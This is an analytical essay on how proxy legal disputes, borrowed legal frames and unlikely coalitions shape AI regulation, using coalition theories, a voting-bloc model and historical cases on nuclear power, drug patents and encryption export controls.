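# How unlikely coalitions and borrowed legal frames shape AI regulation

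## What it means for one dispute to stand in for another

Much of the law that constrains AI companies predates them. Judges apply copyright statutes to the books and articles that language models learn from, regulators apply data-protection rules to the personal details in the same material, and American unions bargain over automation under a 1935 statute. Legislators often decide questions about AI in packages named for other issues. In June 2026, the White House was negotiating such a package with Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration offered to support the Kids Online Safety Act, age verification, and the NO FAKES Act, which would give people rights over digital replicas of their voice and likeness. In return, Congress would override some state AI laws (preemption).

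Those talks were a proxy dispute, meaning a dispute over one matter that also settles part of a wider question about AI, or that someone pursues in the hope that it will. A borrowed legal frame is an existing body of law, made for another purpose, that people use to constrain or protect AI development. Developers use borrowed frames as readily as their critics do. Their main answer to copyright claims is fair use, an American defence that permits some copying without permission, judged case by case. Courts developed it in cases about photocopiers and video recorders, long before AI developers relied on it.

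An unlikely coalition is an alliance of groups that usually oppose each other but want the same measure for different reasons. Ben Sheffner, a lawyer for the Motion Picture Association, described one at a Colorado conference in November 2025 (transcribed in Silicon Flatirons' *AI and the Future of Copyright Politics*, 2026). He used to disagree with news organisations' lawyers, who thought most things were fair use. Now newspapers are suing AI companies because chatbots take their readers, and film studios are suing because image generators reproduce their characters.

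Safety-relevant policy means rules on severe risks from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. These rules cover testing, security, incident reporting, independent audits, and the power to halt a model.

### Three situations under one word

People who call a lawsuit or a bill a "proxy" can mean quite different things by it.

People who say that one dispute stands in for another may mean that a group is using a law strategically, to slow AI or steer it. PauseAI (2024), a campaign to halt training of the most powerful models, proposed a ban on training with copyrighted material and listed it among measures that slow AI down, writing that it "slows down progress towards superintelligence". In the same line, PauseAI also credits the ban with helping on copyright and inequality, so even in this clear case there is more than one motive.

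They may instead mean spillover. An illustrator who sues the maker of an image generator wants payment, credit or control over the work, and may have no view about frontier models. But if the court decides that training requires a licence, every developer has to take the ruling into account. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, notes that without fair use it is unclear whether training on massive collections of text could continue.

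The remaining possibility is attachment, where a third party attaches its aim to a dispute that others began. The June 2026 offer is an example, since the push to override state AI laws did not come from parents' groups. *ARTificial* (2024), an essay in the *Yale Law Journal*, alleges something similar about copyright, that technology companies and the old creative intermediaries are refighting their battles over web scraping and linking, with artists supplying the moral standing. Some people worried about AI risk have openly considered attachment. *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites*, a post for readers of the forum LessWrong, reports that friends of its author favoured siding with workers who resist automation because doing so would incidentally slow AI. The author has little objection to a person who says "I agree with delaying AI, but not for that reason", but worries about deeper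 alliances.

Artists, workers and privacy advocates have good reason to dislike having their claims called proxies, because they pursue those claims as ends in themselves. The word suggests that a claim is less real than the "actual" issue, and makes it easier for somebody else to trade away. Yu and Hutson's *Visible to the Court* (2026) includes a federal case in which teachers alleged that a tutoring company took their facial geometry without permission to train facial recognition. Their complaint does not depend on whether superintelligence ever arrives. EFF, a digital-rights group that opposes the copyright suits, thinks the developers have the better legal argument but still grants that creators have "a legitimate gripe". The objection seems right about motives, but the definition still holds, because a sincere claim can stand in for the wider question as fully as a tactical one.

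Public statements are weak evidence of which of the three situations applies, since every party has reason to lead with its most sympathetic purpose. Settlement terms are better evidence. A plaintiff whose grievance is unpaid use should accept payment, while one who wants less AI should refuse it, because a fully licensed model is just as capable as an unlicensed one. The remedies that plaintiffs request are weaker evidence than they seem. Quite a few copyright complaints ask for the destruction of models, but lawyers ask for the maximum so that they have something to give up, and EFF sees the litigation as an elaborate scramble for leverage in settlement talks. Other useful evidence includes who pays for a suit and whether the plaintiffs held the same view of the law before AI threatened them.

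For attachment, the best sign may be how the original claimants react. Two weeks after news of the June offer, Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) reported that child-safety groups were uncomfortable with the override of state laws that their bill was supposed to carry. Many cases will be a mixture. Disconnect, a technology newsletter, described threatened professions that saw copyright as a "legal speed bump" for AI adoption, which is both a grievance and a strategy.

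### What the borrowed laws protect and what they can order

Copyright gives authors exclusive rights to reproduce and distribute their work and to make derivatives of it. *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that those rights can apply both when a developer copies works for training and when a model produces something too close to an original. They cover expression but not ideas, facts or styles, so an illustrator cannot own a manner of drawing. In American law, copyright is meant to benefit the public, and Transformer's *The AI copyright question has no easy answers* quotes the constitutional aim to "promote the progress of science and useful arts". The rights holder, often a publisher or record label, may sue. The court then weighs four factors, which Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation* lists as the purpose of the use, the nature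 of the work, the amount taken, and the effect on the work's market. A winning plaintiff can get damages, up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, and an order to stop. The court may also order the destruction of infringing copies, which some plaintiffs say should include the model, though judges have discretion to refuse. Pamela Samuelson, a copyright scholar at Berkeley, told the Silicon Flatirons conference in Colorado that copyright "is not a jobs program" and that no other existing law could bring down the generative AI industry all at once.

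Data-protection law protects people's interest in how others collect and use information about them. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and its British version, a company needs a legal basis to process personal data. People can ask to see their data and, in many circumstances, object to its use or demand its erasure. They can also complain to a regulator or sue for compensation. The regulator has stronger powers, since it can order a company to stop processing and can fine a large firm up to 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. The United States has no general federal equivalent, so plaintiffs there rely on narrower statutes such as Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, which lets individuals sue over face scans and fingerprints. In some settlements, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, has required companies to delete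 models built on improperly obtained data.

Labour law protects workers' power to act together. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 lets most private-sector employees in the United States form a union, and requires the employer to bargain with it in good faith over pay, hours and working conditions. A union can therefore demand limits on AI in the workplace and strike to get them. The board that enforces the Act can order an employer to resume bargaining, or order reinstatement and back pay, but it cannot set the contract's terms. The Act does not cover genuine freelancers, who include many illustrators and translators. Some European systems give staff a say earlier. In Germany, an elected works council can block technology that monitors employees until the council has agreed terms or an arbitration panel has ruled. In all these systems, the agreement binds the employer, which is usually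 a company that uses AI and rarely the one that developed it.

Lim's *Polyphonic AI Regulation* adds two other legal regimes, antitrust law, which protects competition, and the right of publicity, which protects a person's identity from commercial use. Lim argues that each regime should keep its own logic while regulators coordinate.

Nobody wrote copyright, data-protection or labour law to address loss of control, where operators can no longer correct or stop an AI system, or mass-casualty misuse, such as using a model to help build a biological weapon. The structure of these laws also suits such risks poorly, because they protect particular interests of identifiable people, such as an author, a person whose data a company holds, or a group of employees. They can sometimes apply before harm occurs, but only to protect those interests, and a model that might help someone build a weapon may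 not have infringed any of them.

The American court record supports this. Yu and Hutson reviewed 559 federal opinions from 2006 to April 2026 in which AI was central to the dispute. They counted 135 on intellectual property and 43 on data protection, but found none on safety and certification, a category on their initial list of policy problems. This is partly because courts have no means of certifying AI systems in general. Still, it is hard to avoid their broader conclusion that outcomes in federal court depend less on where AI does harm than on which harms existing statutes recognise.

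### Four effects

Proxy disputes can affect safety-relevant policy by changing binding duties, the available information, the pace and cost of AI development, or the votes and time left for safety law. A change is an advance if it brings rules on severe risks closer or makes them work better, and a distortion if it pulls duties, money or attention towards something that does not correspond to those risks.

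In *Federal Trade Commission v. Click Profit*, a federal court found that sellers of an online business scheme had broken the ordinary ban on deception with false or unsubstantiated claims about their use of AI. The same ban would plausibly apply to a frontier developer that misled customers about its safety tests, without a new law from Congress. That would be a modest advance towards binding duties. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026) favours repurposing existing law in this way, but concedes that consumer-protection and accountability laws have so far reached AI only in isolated cases and a few jurisdictions. According to Complete Music Update's *US Senators propose new law to ban AI companies* (2025), a bill proposed in July 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would bar AI companies from training on copyrighted works and also cover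 personal data. This bill would create a distortion, because its copyright duty depends on where the training data came from, not on what the model can do. A firm that licensed all its training text could build a model of any capability, while a small music generator trained on unlicensed songs would break the law.

Lawsuits can also bring out information. In the *New York Times* case against OpenAI and Microsoft, as Solow-Niederman recounts in *AI and Doctrinal Collapse* (2026), the news publishers pressed for OpenAI's "output logs", the record of what its models produce for users. These logs could show how people misuse a model as well as whether it repeats newspaper articles, although courts often restrict who may see them. But the threat of liability also has a distorting effect, because it probably strengthens a company's reasons for secrecy. Solow-Niederman observes that OpenAI has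 called its training data public, and so free of copyright and privacy restrictions, while refusing to disclose the same data on the grounds that it is proprietary. A company that withholds its training data keeps a novelist from finding out whether it includes a stolen copy of their book, and also keeps an auditor from finding out whether it includes dangerous biology papers.

The effect PauseAI wanted was on pace and cost. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026), a study of why organisations abandon AI systems, notes that complying with privacy and copyright law may require opt-outs, "machine unlearning" (removing the influence of particular data from a trained model) or withdrawing the system. If a frontier developer had to delay a release for this, testers would have more time, which would help if somebody used it. But the cost can fall on the wrong firms. Samuelson pointed out that a licensing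 mandate introduced now would be a barrier to entry, because companies that trained earlier used the material for free and later ones would have to pay. The leading developers could end up with fewer rivals and no new safety duties.

The effect on votes and legislative time is the hardest to measure. Axios reported that when the Trump administration had earlier tried to override state AI laws, advocacy groups and state lawmakers inundated Republicans with objections. Where such resistance preserves a state's frontier-safety law, it is an advance, because people with no particular interest in catastrophic risk have supplied votes that safety advocates could not have found alone. The June talks are an imperfect example of the distortion. Axios took them as a sign that Congress was unlikely to act through a separate bipartisan bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, which would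 have required certain developers to address risks before releasing models. But that bill would itself have overridden state AI laws for three years, and the talks may have revealed its weakness without causing it.

### Different evidence for different stages

No single kind of evidence can trace a dispute from motive to enacted rule. Surveys and experiments show what people want and which arguments persuade them. Campaign filings show who paid. Court records show which claims judges were willing to consider, while regulators' decisions and union contracts show what was ordered or agreed to. Drafting histories show which words changed, and roll calls show who accepted the final bargain. An obvious initial motive may leave no trace in the rule, and a rule may reduce severe risks even though none of its backers cared about them.

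Even neighbouring stages of litigation can look very different. Lawfare cites a count of 105 copyright suits against AI companies, some of them delayed by preliminary fights over issues such as venue and jurisdiction. Yu and Hutson, who read only judges' written opinions, found 29 in which people sued an AI system's owner for using their intellectual property in training. The most common pairing in their intellectual-property cases was one owner of AI technology suing another, which accounted for 57 opinions.

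## Theories of why unlike groups join forces and issues get tied together

Court files and roll calls can show that a record label and a safety campaigner wanted the same rule, but seldom why they ended up on the same side or whether either would leave for a better offer. Political scientists and economists have studied these questions since the 1950s and disagree, particularly about how long to expect an alliance of unlike groups to last.

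### How a private quarrel becomes a public one

The American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider (1957), in *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope*, argued that the outcome of a conflict depends heavily on who takes part. If Harry joins a fight between Tom and Dick, the balance of forces changes whatever he does. The winning side should therefore try to keep the fight small, while the losing side should try to bring in more people. Schattschneider called these strategies the privatisation and socialisation of conflict. He thought the most effective way to fix an outcome in advance was to keep the matter out of public hands entirely.

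An illustrator is unlikely to outbargain the developer of an image generator in private. A lawsuit brings in a judge, the press and other illustrators, and a bill in Congress brings in people outside the profession. The developer can limit the dispute to two parties again by buying a licence or settling on confidential terms.

Widening a conflict has a drawback, because conflicts compete with one another. Schattschneider assumed that they differ in intensity and that stronger ones displace weaker ones. A campaign therefore has less to fear from its declared opponents than from "a flank attack by bigger collateral, inconsistent and irrelevant competitors" for the public's attention. In *The Displacement of Conflicts*, a chapter of his 1960 book *The Semisovereign People*, he drew the public as a circle with a line across it. If the angle of the line changes, the same people fall into different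 camps, and some former enemies end up on the same side. This is roughly what happened to the lawyers for film studios and newspapers who used to disagree about fair use.

In the same chapter, he described political coalitions as collections of lesser interests "held together by a dominant interest". This should worry any group with a lesser interest. A group concerned about losing control of AI gains many allies by joining a campaign about children and chatbots, but the campaign is still about children, and its leaders will decide which demands to give up first.

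Schattschneider offered all this as a way of looking at politics and granted that nobody could prove it. The political scientists Baumgartner and Jones (1991) later made similar ideas measurable in *The Politics of Disequilibrium*, their proposal for a book on how powerful industries lose. They followed eight American issues over the twentieth century, including pesticides, smoking and car safety, and compared press coverage and other records of attention with policy changes. Policy tended to change little for long periods and then a great deal in short bursts.

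Baumgartner and Jones begin their explanation with limited attention. A government can deal with thousands of issues at once only because a small community of specialists handles each of them out of public view. Where a single interest dominates such a community, they call it a policy monopoly. A monopoly depends on rules about who may take part and on a favourable policy image, the way people commonly understand the issue. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006) describes an image as a mixture of factual information and emotive appeals. For instance, promoters of nuclear power faced fewer constraints while the public associated it with progress than after people came to associate it with danger.

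When an issue's image changes, people who had stayed out of it feel entitled to an opinion. These newcomers usually want change, and the issue may move up to Congress and the president, who can handle only a few issues at a time. Baumgartner and Jones, in *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, give two reasons why change can then reinforce itself. People imitate one another, as donors do when they back a candidate who already seems likely to win. People also judge a complicated question by one or two of its aspects at a time, and can switch sides when their attention moves to a different aspect. A legislator who has judged AI by its effect on economic growth might judge it differently after hearing from a bereaved parent, without changing their values.

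A group can also get its issue onto the agenda by taking it to a different institution. In a 1991 article excerpted in *Agenda entrance*, Baumgartner and Jones presented this tactic, venue shopping, as a separate route from mobilising a larger public. Each venue has its own language, participants and limits, so a campaigner who changes venue usually has to change the argument too. This explains much of the appeal of borrowed legal frames. Since existing statutes do not cover loss of control over AI, people who worry about it have a reason to support a claim that a court can hear, such as a copyright claim over copied books.

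Baumgartner and Jones's theory fits AI imperfectly. It best explains how old policy monopolies break up, whereas AI policy is a young field in which many participants have yet to form settled views. If the theory still holds there, the present burst of attention may create the first monopoly instead of destroying one. Institutions that a government sets up during a burst often outlast the public's interest, so whether the early ones deal with copying, children's safety or the testing of frontier models could matter for a long time.

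### Allies with different reasons

The best-known account of unlikely coalitions concerns alcohol. Baptists supported laws that closed bars on Sundays because they disapproved of drinking, and bootleggers supported the same laws because closed bars sent them customers. Bruce Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), used the pair to explain what he had seen as a government economist in the 1970s. He had arrived to review costly regulations, expecting to teach the regulators some economics. Many of them already knew it, and some people in the regulated industries feared he would succeed in getting rid of the rules. Yandle concluded that companies often want regulation because it can protect them from competitors and new technology. Regulators prefer rules that are simple to enforce and do not upset legislators.

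Sixteen years later, Yandle made the claim more exact in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*. He argued that social regulation lasts when both groups demand it, and that neither moral argument nor campaign money is enough alone. The Baptists may care most about the principle, but the details matter to the bootleggers, who would not support a ban on *drinking* on Sundays because they want less competition and have no objection to alcohol. They can also rely on the Baptists to monitor enforcement, and the two groups need never meet.

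Yandle's best illustration is the American clean-air law of 1977, which required every new coal-fired power station to install expensive scrubbers, whether or not it burned dirty coal. Most environmental groups welcomed the rule. So did groups tied to high-sulphur coal in the eastern United States, since power stations that had to buy scrubbers anyway had less reason to buy cleaner western coal. The scrubber requirement points to the bootleggers because a simple limit on emissions would also have served clean air. Yandle's other clues include stricter standards for newcomers and exemptions for existing firms. This pattern closely matches Samuelson's warning that a new copyright-licensing mandate would favour developers who had already trained their models.

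Applied loosely, the theory fits too many cases, because almost any rule makes money for somebody. Yandle remarked that, to anyone who knows the theory, bootleggers and Baptists "seem to come out of the woodwork". After protection of the northern spotted owl closed millions of acres of federal forest to loggers, Weyerhaeuser, a timber company, earned 81 per cent more in one quarter than a year earlier. The profit alone does not show that the company helped bring about the protection. Yandle also reports that Weyerhaeuser employed biologists to search for owl habitat outside its own timberland, which is better evidence because it concerns something the company did.

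The group that supplies the moral argument may also have to change when the administration does. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a later review by another economist with experience of several administrations, finds such alliances everywhere but concludes that the winning moral arguments vary dramatically between administrations. A firm that wants a particular AI rule might need to ally with child-safety advocates under one president and national-security experts under the next.

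Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith based their advocacy coalition framework on beliefs instead of profits. *The advocacy coalition framework* (Weible and Nohrstedt, 2012) describes three levels of belief. Deep core beliefs are basic values. Policy core beliefs concern a whole area of policy, such as whether governments should restrain AI development at all. Secondary beliefs concern narrower matters, such as which agency should run a test. A coalition consists of people who share policy core beliefs and coordinate their actions. Under pressure, they are expected to give up secondary beliefs first.

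On these assumptions, the line-up of allies and opponents in a major controversy should stay fairly stable for a decade or so. An unlikely coalition, whose members agree on a measure but hold different policy core beliefs, should be short-lived. Shared beliefs make coordination easier, and allies without them have to keep renegotiating. Such allies can instead unite around an exaggerated view of how powerful and malicious their opponents are, a tendency the framework calls the "devil shift".

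In American car-pollution policy, coalitions of interest groups, legislators, local governments and agencies stayed relatively stable over 26 years, but Weible and Nohrstedt also cite research in which members defected. One of the framework's hypotheses is that leaders of groups that exist for a cause have less freedom to shift position than leaders of groups that exist for material benefit. This may help explain who leaves, and it suggests that a publisher could leave a coalition more easily than PauseAI.

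Yandle's claim that rules last and Sabatier's claim that alliances are short-lived can both be right, because a rule can outlive the coalition that passed it. After the vote, a firm that profits from the rule has a strong reason to defend it alone, and repeal would take a new majority, so an unlikely coalition only has to hold until the law passes.

Differences between members can help a coalition. Weible and Nohrstedt list the resources that coalitions use: legal authority, public opinion, information, people to mobilise, money and skilful leadership. A record label, a union and a group of AI researchers would have a wider range of these than three record labels, and legislators may take agreement between usual opponents as a sign that a measure is safe to support. Win rates alone could not show that diversity helps, because unlike groups probably find it easiest to agree on measures that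 were already popular. A fair test would compare diverse and uniform coalitions that worked on similar measures with similar money and public support.

### How tying issues together builds and breaks a majority

Issue linkage lets groups with no beliefs in common strike a bargain. Suppose three voting blocs of equal size decide by majority. Bloc A mainly wants safety testing of frontier models (S). Bloc B mainly wants performers to have rights over their likenesses (L). Bloc C is friendly to AI developers and mainly wants preemption of state AI laws (P). Each number is a bloc's gain or loss compared with no new law.

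| Proposal | A | B | C | Against no new law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | +3 | −1 | −1 | fails |
| L | −1 | +3 | −1 | fails |
| S + L | +2 | +2 | −2 | passes |
| P | −3 | 0 | +3 | no majority |
| L + P | −4 | +3 | +2 | passes |

Neither safety testing nor likeness rights can pass alone, although each would produce more gain than loss in total. This is because a majority vote counts how many blocs favour a proposal, not how strongly they feel. Linking the two issues lets both pass. Bloc A accepts a small loss on likeness rights in return for a large gain on testing, and bloc B does the reverse. Both end up 2 points ahead without changing their views on either issue. The trade works only because each bloc cares most about a different issue. If A lost 4 points on likeness rights instead of 1, the package would leave it worse off and it would refuse.

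C can use the same method to break up the coalition. It offers B likeness rights together with preemption. B does not care about preemption, so this package gives B its full 3 points, one more than the deal with A, in which B loses a point to safety testing. B defects, and A falls to −4. A can bid again, but even if it weakened the testing rule until B lost nothing from it, its offer would only match C's.

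C's winning package, L + P, can also be defeated. A and C would both choose preemption alone over it, because A would lose 3 points instead of 4 and C would gain 3 instead of 2. But A and B would choose the original S + L over preemption alone. Each package loses to another, so the blocs could keep switching between them forever. Baumgartner and Jones present their history of sudden policy changes as an empirical counterpart to William Riker's argument that politics has no stable outcome in this sense.

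In practice, procedures such as a deadline or a committee chair's power to decide which packages come to a vote stop the cycle. Schattschneider called the definition of alternatives "the supreme instrument of power", and in this example whoever picks the final pair of packages can pick the winner. Foresight also helps, because it gives C a reason to keep likeness rights in the package. Preemption alone leaves B indifferent and would then have only C's support against the existing law.

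Allies should be harder to split when one provision serves them both than when each has its own provision in a shared bill, because an opponent can easily separate the two provisions. A duty to disclose training data, for example, might serve both novelists and safety auditors. Legislators can put almost anything into a package, but a judge in a copyright case cannot add safety testing to the ruling, so linkage is mainly a tool for legislatures and private negotiations.

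### A model of a divided movement

Coalitions can also fail without any rival offer, because potential members do not think joining is worthwhile. Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, modelled this kind of failure to understand why people whose jobs AI may take later do so little for the artists and writers whose jobs it is taking now.

Their model is a series of battles between a movement against replacing people with AI, which has m parts, and an opposing side with n parts. The movement wins overall once it has won n more battles than it has lost, and loses overall once it has lost m more than it has won. The opposing side has s times the movement's total strength. Each side spreads its strength equally over its parts, so the movement's odds in any one battle are n to sm. A standard result about gamblers who play until one of them is ruined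 then gives q, the movement's chance of winning overall:

q = (1 − (sm/n)^m) / (1 − (sm/n)^(m+n))

When sm = n, every battle is a coin toss and the chance is simply q = m/(m+n).

Against an opponent that is twice as strong (s = 2) and has two parts (n = 2), a united movement (m = 1) wins with probability 0.33. That probability falls to 0.20 if the movement splits into two parts and to 0.06 if it splits into four. Park and Tegmark prove that complete unity is the best structure against any sufficiently strong opponent.

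Members still have to want unity. Suppose that the movement could go from m0 parts to a smaller number, m1, and that this would cost each member an amount c now. If the movement wins, the member receives a benefit b in every future period. People usually value later benefits less than immediate ones, so the model multiplies a benefit that arrives ℓ periods from now by e^(−rℓ), where r measures the member's impatience. Added up over all future periods, the benefit is worth b/(e^r − 1) today. Staying divided therefore has an expected value of q(m0)·b/(e^r − 1), while uniting has an expected value of q(m1)·b/(e^r − 1) − c. The member agrees to unite only if

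(q(m1) − q(m0)) · b/(e^r − 1) > c

The left-hand side is the increase in the chance of winning, multiplied by what winning is worth today. In the example, going from two parts to one increases the chance by 0.13. For that increase, a patient member with r = 0.05 would give up to 2.6 periods' worth of benefit, while an impatient one with r = 0.5 would give up at most a fifth of one period's benefit.

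Park and Tegmark name five kinds of member who refuse to unite. Myopic members have a high r, and naive members underestimate b compared with c. Collaborationists think b is negative, so they expect to gain if the other side wins. Defeatists think unity would make no difference because the opponent is so strong, and complacent members think the same because it is so weak. The formula shows how these opposite errors lead to the same refusal. For an opponent with two parts, it gives the following chances of winning, depending on how strong a member believes the opponent is.

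| Believed strength of opponent (s) | Chance if united | Chance in two parts | Gain from uniting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.80 | −0.04 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Alarm should therefore help a movement unite only up to a point. The devil shift might bind allies together when their opponent looks twice as strong as they are, but demoralise them when it looks ten times as strong. Against a weak opponent, the movement does slightly better if it is split in two, because it can then survive losing its first battle.

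The case for unity also depends on the stronger side winning battles fairly reliably. Park and Tegmark include a version of the model with a randomness parameter, R, which replaces sm/n with (sm/n)^(1/R), so that R = 1 gives the formula above. If R is 5 and the opponent is as before, the movement's chances are 0.33 as one group, 0.43 in two parts and 0.47 in four. Splitting up now helps because it lets the movement survive more bad luck. This may be relevant to copyright, where fair use rulings are hard to predict and several separate plaintiffs could plausibly do better than one united group.

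The model's assumption of a single common opponent is harder to accept, because a film studio may sue the maker of an image generator and also want to replace its own writers with AI. Park and Tegmark suggest that in the Hollywood strikes of 2023, the studios underestimated a threat they shared with writers and actors. It seems at least as likely that the studios knew they had two conflicting interests.

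In the model, victory is also a single outcome that everyone in the movement wants, so members cannot bargain over what it will contain. This rules out the defection in the three-bloc example. Bloc B left because C offered it more, not because it was impatient or had misjudged its own interests or anyone's strength. If real coalitions mostly break up in this way, warning their members about the threat from AI will not hold them together.

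In another respect, the model makes uniting too easy. Any member can veto unity, but nobody can stay outside and still benefit. In practice, a translator who contributes nothing to a novelists' lawsuit benefits if the novelists establish that AI training requires a licence. Groups in the model also keep their total strength when they merge, whereas real supporters sometimes leave because they dislike their new allies.

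Park and Tegmark support the model with examples, from Napoleon's first Italian campaign to anti-littering advertisements by a group that packaging companies founded. They also quote AI executives whose remarks could encourage defeatism or complacency, but acknowledge that the remarks do not prove an intent to divide anyone. These examples illustrate the model more than they test it, because Park and Tegmark chose conflicts in which division mattered and did not look for divided movements that won.

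### Predictions to check against the record

Researchers can use lists of witnesses, signatories and donors to track how long alliances last. If Sabatier was right, groups that share policy core beliefs should appear together on these lists from one AI bill to the next, while alliances of convenience should break up within a few years, often as soon as their bill passes or fails. Publishers and studios should leave alliances earlier than campaign groups.

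Drafting histories are the best place to look for bootleggers. If Yandle is right that lasting regulation needs both bootleggers and Baptists, successive drafts of a law should gain details that help a well-funded ally against its competitors but do little for the law's stated purpose, such as an exemption for models that companies have already trained. If AI rules regularly pass and survive without such a beneficiary, his claim would look wrong.

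Defections can help decide between Park and Tegmark's explanation and the one from issue linkage. If members leave because they underestimate the threat, people in surveys and experiments should become more willing to support unfamiliar allies when given information about it, at least until the cause begins to look hopeless. If members leave for better offers, they should do so soon after the bill changes to give them what they originally wanted.

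Schattschneider's argument implies that claimants who lose in court will take their case to Congress or a state government, and that those who obtain a good licence will stop pressing their claims. Baumgartner and Jones's theory implies that change will come in clusters, with several venues acting soon after the public image of AI shifts. Small, evenly spaced changes would count against their theory.

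The three-bloc example suggests that safety testing requirements are likely to be among the first provisions dropped from a package whenever a majority can form without the bloc that wants them. They are more likely to survive when the same clause also does something that another ally needs.

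## Earlier technology fights and what the case studies found

The five disputes below ended years ago and allow a first test of those predictions. In each, groups that seldom agreed fought over a new technology or who should control it, often using a borrowed legal frame. A blocking coalition tries to stop a proposal or project, so its members only have to agree that it is bad. An enacting coalition wants a new rule, so its members have to agree on a text and get it past every committee, chamber and official able to stop it.

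### Nuclear power and environmental review

Baumgartner and Jones recall that Americans in 1955 believed nuclear electricity would be "too cheap to meter" and two decades later were equally sure it was dangerous. To date the change, they traced the issue through each institution that dealt with it, coding the tone of magazine headlines and counting congressional hearings. Coverage had turned mostly critical by the early 1970s, and more committees then took up the subject. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania came too late to have started nuclear power's decline.

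Critics of nuclear power at first had few ways to challenge it, because the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated the industry, and a single joint committee in Congress oversaw the agency. The National Environmental Policy Act, in force from 1970, gave them another way by requiring every federal agency to study the environmental effects of its major decisions. Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, who were worried about hot water flowing into Chesapeake Bay, used the Act to sue the AEC. The AEC had allowed its licensing boards to ignore environmental questions that nobody raised. In 1971, a federal appeals court ruled for the opponents, holding that the AEC had to weigh those questions itself in every case. Licensing largely stopped for about a year and a half while the agency rewrote its procedures, but the Calvert Cliffs plant still opened in 1975.

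The Act set no safety standard, so an agency that had properly studied the effects could still approve the plant. Licensing law gave critics a better way to challenge accident risks, because it required the AEC to protect the public from radiation. At hearings that began in 1972, the Union of Concerned Scientists and other groups challenged the emergency systems meant to cool a reactor's core if it loses its normal coolant. The hearings exposed doubts among the AEC's own staff, and the agency tightened its requirements at the end of 1973.

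Nuclear plants became safer and more expensive, but environmental review probably contributed more to the cost than to the safety. Charles Komanoff, an energy economist, found in *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981) that the real cost of building each unit of nuclear capacity more than doubled between 1971 and 1978. He attributed much of the increase to safety standards that regulators tightened as the number of reactors grew. High interest rates and slower growth in electricity demand also hurt the industry, and utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978. They kept building coal plants, whose air pollution kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does, so it is much less clear that the public became safer.

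### Patents, trade and medicines

The TRIPS agreement, which took effect in 1995, requires members of the World Trade Organization to protect copyright and to grant patents lasting at least 20 years, including on medicines. In *Private Power, Public Law* (2003), the political scientist Susan Sell traced the agreement largely to a committee of about a dozen American corporations, among them drug, computer and chemical companies. They persuaded the US government to treat weak patent protection abroad as a barrier to trade.

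Moving intellectual property from the United Nations agency that handled it to trade negotiations changed the bargain. The agency had little enforcement power, whereas trade negotiators could offer market access and threaten sanctions. Developing countries accepted the patent rules partly in return for better access to rich countries' markets for textiles and farm goods, and partly because the United States was threatening them with tariffs.

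The coalition that later contested TRIPS included AIDS activists, Médecins Sans Frontières, makers of generic drugs, and the governments of South Africa, Brazil and India. They framed the dispute as one about public health. About 40 drug companies had sued South Africa over a law that would help it obtain cheaper medicines, but they dropped the suit in April 2001 after an international outcry. That November, WTO ministers meeting in Doha declared that TRIPS should not prevent governments from protecting public health. They confirmed that a government could issue a compulsory licence, which lets another company make a patented drug without the patent owner's consent.

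The patents remained, and a compulsory licence was of little use to a country without drug factories, because TRIPS required production under such a licence to be mainly for the home market. In 2003, WTO members agreed to waive this rule for exports, but they attached so many conditions that for years the only shipments under the waiver were of an AIDS drug from Canada to Rwanda. Access to AIDS treatment still grew enormously, mostly because of generic competition and new money from donors. The coalition helped make both politically possible, but the legal text it won did little directly to expand access.

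### Encryption as a weapon

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 1996, American arms-export rules classed encryption software as a munition. In 1994, companies generally could not get a licence to export products with keys longer than 40 bits. The government's own public standard used 56-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try, so guessing a 56-bit key takes about 65,000 times as long as guessing a 40-bit one.

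No law limited encryption inside the United States, but the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* explains that the Clinton administration used export rules to influence what encryption was available domestically, because most companies did not want to pay for two versions of a product. In 1993, the administration also proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls. Two federal agencies would each keep half of the chip's key, an arrangement called key escrow, and investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves and listen.

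Kehl, Wilson and Bankston (2015), in *Doomed to Repeat History?*, describe a broad alliance of companies, cryptographers and civil-liberties groups against the Clipper chip. Only two of the 320 public comments the government received were favourable, and 80 per cent of Americans polled in March 1994 opposed the chip. Industry may not have been so united at first. Foley (2019), in *Regulating Contested Reality*, writes that academics fought Clipper while industry leaders supported it and agreed to make or sell compatible products. AT&T fits both accounts, since it agreed to put the chip in a secure telephone and also belonged to a group that sent President Clinton a letter of concern.

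In mid-1994, the computer scientist Matt Blaze showed that users could get round the Clipper chip's surveillance mechanism. This ended Clipper, but the administration still wanted key escrow, now with companies or private agents holding the keys. In October 1996, it offered a temporary licence to export 56-bit encryption products to firms that committed to building these "key recovery" systems. Eleven companies, including Apple and IBM, formed an alliance to develop them, and more than 40 others later joined. Jim Bidzos, head of the encryption company RSA Data Security, was part of the alliance, but he attacked key recovery in the *New York Times* in September 1997.

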